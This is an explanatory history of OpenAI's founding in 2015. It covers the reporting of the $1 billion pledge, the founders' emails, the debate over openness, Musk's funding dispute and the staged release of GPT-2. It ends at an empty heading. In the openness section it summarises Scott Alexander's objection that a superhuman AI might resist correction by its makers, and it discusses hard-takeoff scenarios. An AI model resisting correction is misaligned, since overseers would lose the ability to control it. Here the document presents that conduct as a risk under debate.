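# John Markoff's 2015 New York Times report on OpenAI's founding

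## What was announced in December 2015 and how it was reported

"Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded by Silicon Valley Investors," John Markoff's December 2015 report in The New York Times, covers the launch of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with funding pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology figures. Its founders argued that AI would be safer if many people had it than if only a few did. Musk later sued over the terms of the founding, and the case went to trial in 2026. This account does not draw on the text of Markoff's article; the facts of the launch come from OpenAI's announcement and other coverage from the same days.

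Markoff joined the Times in March 1988, according to the Computer History Museum, and published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book about humans and robots, in 2015. He was on the Times reporting team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting, and he retired from his full-time post a year after the OpenAI launch, according to Edge's *John Markoff*.

### AI research before the launch

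A handful of companies did much of the leading AI research in 2015. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, listed Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu, as well as universities closely tied to commercial interests. She wrote that these groups often published their results, but that commerce guided what they worked on. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind was working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

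Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind. His biographer Walter Isaacson writes in Time that Musk once told Hassabis he was building rockets for Mars because a colony there might preserve human consciousness through a war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into the company to monitor its work. By the end of 2015 he had also committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley luminaries have pledged $1 billion*.

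Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled a dinner with Musk that people now treat as OpenAI's origin. He said the dinner was explicitly about AI, but that there were many such dinners that summer.

### The founding announcement

OpenAI announced its founding on Friday, December 11, 2015, in a blog post titled "Introducing OpenAI", signed by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Much of the post explains deep learning, in which a programmer builds a flexible system that adapts to data instead of writing a new algorithm for each problem. The rest describes the kind of organisation the founders wanted, its members and its funders.

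OpenAI (2015) began by describing itself as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners to pay a surplus to. Brockman and Sutskever argued that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, and that when it does, the world will need a leading research institution that can put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They said a nonprofit can do that because it aims "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Altman made the same point to Quartz, saying that OpenAI had "no fiduciary duty to shareholders" and that he hoped this would let it work with a wide range of companies and universities.

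Some observers wanted more than nonprofit status. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015), a journal for the charitable sector, took the choice as a sign that the founders wanted no profit motive in OpenAI, "at least on its face". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly whose remarks the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reproduced, said that removing a financial incentive does not by itself stop things from going wrong. He also asked who would define the good outcome, given that some backers held libertarian views that the wider public might not share. Higginbotham welcomed the project but regretted that it included no one from outside the technology world, such as people from Washington or activists from communities already harmed by biased algorithms. The post did little to address such questions, naming Altman and Musk as co-chairs but describing no other governance arrangements.

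Sutskever, until then a scientist at Google, became research director, and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The other seven members of the founding group were the engineers and scientists Andrej Karpathy, Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell. OpenAI also had five advisers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Alan Kay.

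In the post, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "human-level AI" and imagined systems that match people "on virtually every intellectual task", but they did not use the term AGI. OpenAI's later Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition focuses on paid work and requires systems to do better than people.

### The billion dollars

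Six people and three organisations were donating: Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, which was attached to Y Combinator. OpenAI wrote that "these funders have committed $1 billion" and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

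A commitment is a promise to give money later. The post gave no donor's share, no schedule and no conditions, so a reader could not tell how much OpenAI held on the day of the launch. (In a later post, OpenAI (2024) attributed the figure to Musk's urging and put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others.)

Several outlets kept close to the original wording. Quartz used "pledged", as did AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the founders as "committing" the sum. Business Insider's *Elon Musk just formed a new company* used "secured commitments", which is slightly firmer than any wording in the post.

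Other coverage described the promised money as if OpenAI already had it. The Next Web gave OpenAI "nearly $1 billion in funding". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) reported that the company launched "with $1 billion in donations", and its headline described the founders as already spending the money. In Fortune on launch day, Higginbotham wrote that the backers had banded together to "invest" $1 billion and that OpenAI would spend only a small part of the $1 billion "donated". Neither verb fits, because a nonprofit has no stake to sell to an investor hoping for a return, and "donated" implies that the money had already changed hands. Five days later, in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (2015), she wrote "committed".

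Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* was the most careful to attribute the figure, writing that the founders "claim to have garnered" a billion dollars, though it went on to call the sum a "billion dollar seed". None of this was unusual for same-day reporting, but a reader of the headlines could easily have concluded that OpenAI was one of the richest research institutes in the world, which the announcement did not support.

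### A word that disappeared

One sentence of the founding announcement, about how widely AI should be distributed, has changed since 2015. In the version on OpenAI's website today, the founders believe AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the full copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the launch, in *OpenAI Announced*, the phrase ends "as is possible safely".

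Other copies confirm the longer version. Durusau's blog entry *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), dated 11:55 p.m. on December 11, reproduced the whole post, including the word "safely". Popular Science quoted the same words moments after OpenAI published them, and AFP did so the next day, as did MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

The date of the change is less certain. SiliconANGLE was already quoting the sentence without "safely" on December 13, which suggests the page was edited within about two days, although the journalist could have trimmed the line. The copies don't explain the difference. The current page also has a newer Twitter handle than the 2015 copies and lacks their contact address, so somebody has made routine updates to it. The founders kept writing about safety. The mission statement in OpenAI's first tax filing, reprinted in Stratechery's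 *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, includes the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology". But removing "safely" took out the sentence's limit on distribution.

### The argument for openness

For OpenAI in 2015, openness meant publishing research and sharing patents. It promised that any patents "will be shared with the world", but researchers would only be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code. Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the time of the launch. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their own versions. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted part of the interview in order to dispute it. OpenAI later retreated from publishing on this scale.

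The interview also contains the founders' safety argument, which is only implied in the announcement. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually. He worried that if one company or person alone held such a system, and it malfunctioned or a villain got hold of it, there would be "nothing to counteract it". Levy asked whether open release would also empower him if he were Dr. Evil, the film villain. Musk replied that the founders had debated this "quite a bit". Altman answered that society keeps its Dr. Evils in check because most people are good and can act together, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. On this argument, spreading AI widely is safer than concentrating it, and an organisation with no shareholders to enrich has no reason to hold it back.

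*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a later account that traces this reasoning to the founders' dinner conversations. They compared a few systems controlled by big corporations with many independent ones, and decided that the independent systems would act as checks and balances on each other. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

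The comparison with human society depends on three conditions that Altman did not state. The many AIs must be roughly equal in strength, their owners must be able to control them, and the good majority must have time to respond. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed the last two within a week of the launch.

Alexander considered the possibility of a "hard takeoff", an idea he drew from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks or so. He argued from evolution that this was plausible, since the step from cows to early humans took millions of years but the step from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. A hard takeoff would leave no time for a balance among many owners to form.

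He objected that Altman and Levy discussed who would "use" a superhuman AI as though it were a kitchen appliance. Programs routinely do what their programmers wrote rather than what they meant, and a system more capable than its makers might resist correction. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so open release lets the most careless developer set the pace.

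Alexander granted that OpenAI's model made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Even then he doubted it was worth much, because Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist before Apple and Google outcompeted it.

His objection about control seems harder to answer. OpenAI had warned of the damage AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", and Altman's reply to Levy deals mainly with incorrect use. It also covers a single system that "goes off the rails", since other systems could oppose it. But that works only if the other systems are sound, and systems built from the same published code are likely to share its faults. The objection about speed was harder to judge in 2015. MIT Technology Review, reporting that week from NIPS, the field's largest technical conference, said that even toddler-level intelligence would need far more than deep learning had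 yet delivered.

### The launch as a recruiting pitch

Ben Thompson barely addressed the safety argument in his business newsletter, Stratechery (2015). He wrote that the launch came with high-minded talk about altruism but was "best understood through the lens of business". He focused on a line near the top of the announcement, where the founders say of their goal and structure, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field."

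His argument, which Stratechery reprinted in 2023, was that Google and Facebook had far more data than anyone else, which threatened companies such as Musk's Tesla and the startups around Altman's Y Combinator. Tesla and the startups therefore stood to gain from a strong laboratory that shared its results. To staff one, Musk and Altman had to attract researchers whom the large companies also wanted. As an incentive, they could offer a nonprofit mission that "may help idealist researchers sleep better at night".

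Higginbotham took up this reading in Fortune and added evidence. Altman told her that OpenAI's researchers would have access to Tesla's data, and that he would try to get them data from Y Combinator startups too. She also reported that Apple found it hard to hire AI experts, partly because it did not want to share research results, and that Facebook released code to the public partly to keep its engineers happy. So in 2015 a promise of openness could help an organization hire and keep researchers, whatever its other purposes. OpenAI's first hires are consistent with this. Sutskever came from Google, and Quartz noted that Vagata and Zaremba had both worked with Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun.

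Thompson's claim about recruiting is well supported, since the founders came close to saying the same thing in the line he picked out. His claim about motive is weaker, because results that OpenAI published would reach Google and Facebook as readily as Tesla, and a founder can want both a safer technology and a stronger position for his own company. Altman told Higginbotham he hoped that within a year OpenAI would publish "some seminal paper that drives the state of the art forward", a test of success that was neither commercial nor about safety.

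## What the founders wrote to each other while preparing the launch

In 2015 the public had only the founders' announcement and interviews. OpenAI published several of their private emails in March 2024, in response to a lawsuit by Musk. Musk's lawyers filed more with the court later that year, and the trial in 2026 added others, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists exhibit by exhibit. Both sides chose what to release while trying to win the lawsuit. Most of the emails also went to or from Musk, so they reveal less about what Altman, Brockman and Sutskever told one another.

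### From a Y Combinator project to an independent charity

Altman wrote to Musk on May 25, 2015 that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the researchers would get startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation."

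A month later Altman sent details. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building, try to create the first general AI, and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Patrick Lin asked at the launch who would define a good outcome. In June, Altman and Musk had privately agreed that these five men, who had all made their fortunes in technology, would do so. Of the five, only Altman and Musk remained by December, as co-chairs.

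The founders then argued about what kind of organisation to set up. In October Musk told Altman that governance was critical, because he did not want to pay for something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". On November 20 Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk objected that this sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. He also thought that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

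In another November email, Musk instead proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under the US tax code, with a clear focus on distributing strong AI widely. It would aim to earn more than it spent and put any surplus into its reserves. This was probably the later of the two emails, since Musk mentioned a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman thanked him for a call on November 22.

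In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) quoted the email about a C corp to show that he had doubted the nonprofit form from the start. The charity email weakens that point. On November 20 Musk objected largely to Altman's mix of salary and stock, and within the month he was asking for more or less the organisation that the founders announced. But he had no settled view, and by December 2016 he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

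### A launch written for recruits

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement on November 22. Brockman thought it should mainly appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk wanted a post for the general public, because he saw value in having people "root for us to succeed", with a longer and more technical version for recruits.

By December 8 Musk's priority was recruiting. He told Altman that the opening summary had to be right because everyone would read it and it was "what the press mostly quotes". He added that the announcement's purpose was to attract the best researchers, and that he was not sure Brockman understood this. Musk's draft already contained the line about "the best in the field" that Ben Thompson would pick out a few days later. Thompson had seen none of these emails, but he was right about recruiting. The emails give less support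 to his suggestion that Tesla stood to gain from the laboratory's results. Musk brought up Tesla in November, but to offer OpenAI its sensor data.

Musk, in his draft, and Altman, in his reply an hour later, both promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", with no mention of safety. Someone must therefore have added the words "as is possible safely", which later disappeared from OpenAI's website, in the last three days before publication. Both men also warned in their drafts that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. In the published post, the founders warned instead that the work was difficult.

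At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and he asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. At 12:15, Altman confirmed that Sutskever had "just" given his word. The news, including Sutskever's appointment as research director, was due out at 1:30.

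Brockman wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each, then added $100,000 the day after the launch. By his account, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. The researchers did give up money to join, as the founders had hoped, but OpenAI also paid more to keep them. Musk told Brockman to raise the offers further, because without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders wrote about this rivalry from Altman's first email onwards, but the founding announcement did not mention it.

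### How $100 million became $1 billion

The founders' early funding figure was $100 million. In October 2015, according to The Verge's summary of the exhibit, Altman suggested that Musk commit that amount and asked whether he could donate another $30 million over five years. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI described $100 million as the total that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise.

Musk changed the figure on November 22, in his reply to Brockman's draft. He wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and should say they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment. He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The announcement listed nine funders who "have committed" the money. It did not disclose that Musk had chosen the number for how it would sound, or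 that most of the money might depend on his promise to cover any shortfall.

OpenAI had few or no assets of its own when it launched. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, lists January 7, 2016 as the date it first received assets, almost four weeks after the announcement. YC.org, a Y Combinator charity, accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf at first, so it may already have held some money for OpenAI at launch. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption later in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

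OpenAI reported in its 2024 post that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Together these come to about $135 million, or 13.5 percent of the sum announced. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, gives a total of $130.5 million, or 13 percent.

Musk's own share is harder to pin down, because the figures in circulation differ:

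- In a 2023 post on X, Musk wrote that he had donated about $100 million.
- Varona (2025), in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, reported "over $44 million" at an early stage of the lawsuit.
- The Republic reported $40 million and four Tesla vehicles.
- At trial Musk testified that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

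The $38 million figure is the best documented. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. The last quarterly gift came in May 2017, according to a trial report, *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Five such gifts plus the rent come to $37.7 million. OpenAI's "less than $45 million" is consistent with that total because it is only an upper limit. The figure of more than $44 million is not consistent with it, and four cars would not account for the $6 million difference. The $100 million figure was wrong, as Musk's deposition indicated.

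Musk also contends that his $38 million made up roughly 60 percent of OpenAI's early funding, according to New India Abroad. That would put the early funding at about $63 million. His share of everything the nonprofit raised was closer to 28 percent. Both percentages can be right if most of the other money came later.

The two sides disagree about what Musk owed. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that he "pledged $1 billion" and that the commitment "was never satisfied—not even close". This simplifies his promise, since the announcement credited the billion to all nine funders and Musk had promised only to cover what the others did not give. But his promise still came to nearly as much. If the others gave about $90 million, it covered about $910 million, and he paid $38 million.

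Musk conceded on the witness stand that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars. He said he stopped giving money because he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders in 2017, when they were negotiating over control of a possible for-profit company. He also argued that he had given things of value besides money, including his ideas and reputation, saying, "Without me, it would not exist."

A loss of confidence explains why Musk's quarterly gifts ended, but not their size. At $20 million a year, he would have needed 50 years to reach a billion. In fairness to him, the founders had announced that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, and he kept paying the rent for more than two years after leaving the board in February 2018.

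Nobody seems to have written down when the billion was due or what might release Musk from it. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged at trial that no contract set the terms of his donation. That was a problem for his lawsuit, which depended on conditions he believed he had attached to his gifts, and it is also a problem for anyone who wants to call the pledge a binding debt. In the opening pages of its counterclaims, OpenAI asked the court to restrain Musk and hold him responsible for the harm he had caused, but it did not ask for the rest of the money. It is fair to say that he did not fulfil the pledge, but whether he broke it depends on whether he was entitled to stop giving once he no longer trusted the recipients.

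### Openness, for now

Altman was more guarded about openness in his emails to Musk than in his interview with Steven Levy at the launch. In June he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In October he proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he promised that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

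That rule may never have made it into the bylaws. The copy OpenAI gave California in 2017 has headings for meetings, committees, officers and grants, but none for safety or for releasing technology, though the rule could appear under another heading. Either way, Altman had been planning a veto over dangerous releases only weeks before he told Levy that many AIs would keep a Dr. Evil in check.

Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* reached the founders on January 2, 2016. Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to congratulate Musk on landing a rocket, then warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The writer linked to the essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied to the group within the hour.

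Sutskever accurately summarised the objection that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He did not dispute it. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

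In a parenthesis at the end of his sentence, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. OpenAI ended the quotation just before the parenthesis in the main text of its 2024 post, and again in its counterclaims. The omission matters because the founders had publicly defended openness as a way to keep AI safe, while in this email Sutskever defended it as a way to hire people and treated it as a risk to safety later on.

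Sutskever's answer to Alexander depends on OpenAI recognising when to stop publishing. That is difficult in a hard takeoff, the case Alexander worried about, because it would leave little time to notice that AI is close, and a laboratory cannot take back what it has published. The plan works better if progress is gradual, but Alexander had already granted that openness made the most sense in that case.

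OpenAI has used Musk's "Yup" as evidence that he understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". A one-word reply sent within five minutes is weak evidence of that, and Musk testified in 2026 that the name OpenAI "means open source". However, he approved the same position again in March, when Brockman showed him proposed answers to questions from a Wired fact checker. Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good." Brockman was preparing this answer for a magazine, so he evidently did not regard the reservation as a secret, but the founders had not included it when they launched.

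The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander had drawn on, examined the question at more length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in the journal Global Policy in 2017. He distinguished between openness about a laboratory's source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he worried about the long-term effects of openness in code and science, because it lets competitors catch up. A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and take precautions, but one with rivals close behind may lose the race if it uses any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial to him in both the short and long term.

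Bostrom and Sutskever both favoured sharing early and saw reasons to share less later. But Sutskever wrote of "the science" as a single thing to publish or withhold. Bostrom's analysis implies that a laboratory that stopped publishing its most capable systems would still have good reason to publish its safety research.

### What the certificate promised

OpenAI also made a promise about openness in its certificate of incorporation. Its incorporator, Jonathan Levy, filed the certificate in Delaware on the afternoon of December 8, 2015, the same day Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of the announcement. The certificate commits OpenAI to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also states that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and that no private person is to gain from the corporation.

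The phrases "will seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the clause matched what the founders were writing at the time, citing Altman's "ongoing conversation" and Sutskever's reply. Gonzalez Rogers left out "when applicable" when she quoted the clause in the background to her order, which makes it sound firmer than it was. Musk testified that he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on a review of the corporate charter when he donated. He could fairly have expected a good deal of open-source software from this wording, but it did not oblige OpenAI to release everything.

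OpenAI gave the tax authorities a stronger assurance in its application for tax exemption, dated September 1, 2016. It called regular sharing of its research with the public "central to the mission of OpenAI" and promised to share the software it developed under open-source licences. Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told his co-founders that they could stop sharing the science at some point. The two statements are compatible if the application described only OpenAI's near-term plans, but an official reading it would have had no hint that the policy was temporary.

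The certificate's wording later changed. The Verge's list of exhibits includes articles of incorporation that it dates to December 8, 2015, but the text it quotes cannot be the original because it does not appear in the stamped certificate. In the quoted text, the corporation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it will seek to "distribute" its technology, with no mention of open source. Hedley and colleagues cited amended articles filed on April 23, 2020 for the language about artificial general intelligence.

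OpenAI was still using its original 2015 certificate in August 2017, when it registered in California. The form asked for the articles and all amendments, and OpenAI attached only that certificate. OpenAI therefore probably removed the commitment to open source between then and April 2020. Its mission statement changed on a different schedule. The version for 2018 and 2019, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, still included the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

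## How OpenAI published less and took on investors, 2016 to 2023

In 2015 the founders promised that OpenAI would seek no financial return and that its researchers would share their work. By March 2023 it had taken billions of dollars from investors and would not disclose the size of its best model. OpenAI revised both promises in stages, citing the cost of computing when it took on investors. When it published less, it cited safety at first and later competition as well.

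### The price of large experiments

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Large computing clusters were worth having, he wrote, but they "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and in an update that OpenAI (2024) later published, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, in a single experiment. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

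In July he asked for 5,000 GPUs in place of OpenAI's 600. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that the founders had realised in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The figures they wrote down at the time were lower. Sutskever's $10 billion was a total, not a yearly amount, and in November 2017 Brockman noted that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not yet speed it up. If that amount grew exponentially, it would reach billions within a few years. The charity received less than $150 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to a court motion by OpenAI (2025).

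### The negotiations of 2017

Musk had questioned OpenAI's nonprofit structure in November 2015, before the launch, and again in December 2016. In July 2017 he told Brockman that the structure had definitely been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for the next step.

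The founders agreed to form a company but disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half the shares and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would together appoint three. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to become the new OpenAI.

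Five days later Sutskever and Brockman rejected the terms. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever his current intentions. They had worried that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and did not want to make one possible for Musk. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from raising this earlier. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

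Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". His quarterly gifts had already ended in May, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs during the dispute, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit company and left when he could not have full control of it. The emails largely support this. Musk did offer to reduce his share of the board's votes, but under his rules a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. His four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and kept their four-to-three majority.

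Musk says he was willing to accept a company only if it served the charity, and that his co-founders misled him about their plans. In a court filing, he quoted himself as saying on a September 2017 call that OpenAI should remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The fuller notes of the call, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), weaken this evidence because they show Musk asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a company. But he also said that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

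Musk's complaint about being misled has better support. On September 22, Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On November 6, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Fortune (2026) considered Brockman's notes the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim of fraud, and quoted a September entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

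OpenAI responded that Musk had demanded a firm commitment to the nonprofit, including two more board seats for him and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. They never agreed to it. In the notes, Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed and then formed a company three months later, "it was a lie". He then drafted a more cautious statement about waiting to see how much money they could raise, which looks like an attempt to avoid a false promise. But Fortune reported that he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that day that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The notes are consistent with either reading, but they show that Brockman expected Musk to feel deceived and thought he would have a point.

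### Musk's departure

In January 2018 the founders considered raising money by selling a digital currency. Musk decided against it, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, then wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete seriously with Google. He argued that publishing research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. He recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow".

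Musk forwarded this email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". OpenAI later quoted his email to show that he wanted a merger with Tesla. Musk was also endorsing a message that questioned open research, two years after he replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email on the same subject.

The others did not want to join Tesla. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. In the same email, he said the people he had approached were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite" for investments.

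Musk left the board in February. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing work on AI could have created a conflict of interest for him, and did not mention the dispute over control. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. In December he wrote that without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions a year "immediately or forget it".

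### The Charter and GPT-2

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI first told the public that it expected to become less open. It wrote that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Sutskever had told his co-founders much the same in 2016, without the exception for safety research. The exception resembles what Bostrom had recommended. Musk answered "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him a draft of the Charter a week before publication.

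The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter did not specify who would decide when publishing had become too dangerous.

OpenAI applied the new policy in February 2019 to GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values a network learns from data, and was trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

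OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners almost nine months to study the risks. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, slightly above the previous version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's output about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI considered that too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

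The lack of misuse seemed to support some researchers' view that the original warning had been publicity, but it could equally mean that the delay had worked or that the people OpenAI feared had not yet learned to use such models. The episode showed that one laboratory could gain little time by withholding such a model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

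### A company with a limit on profit

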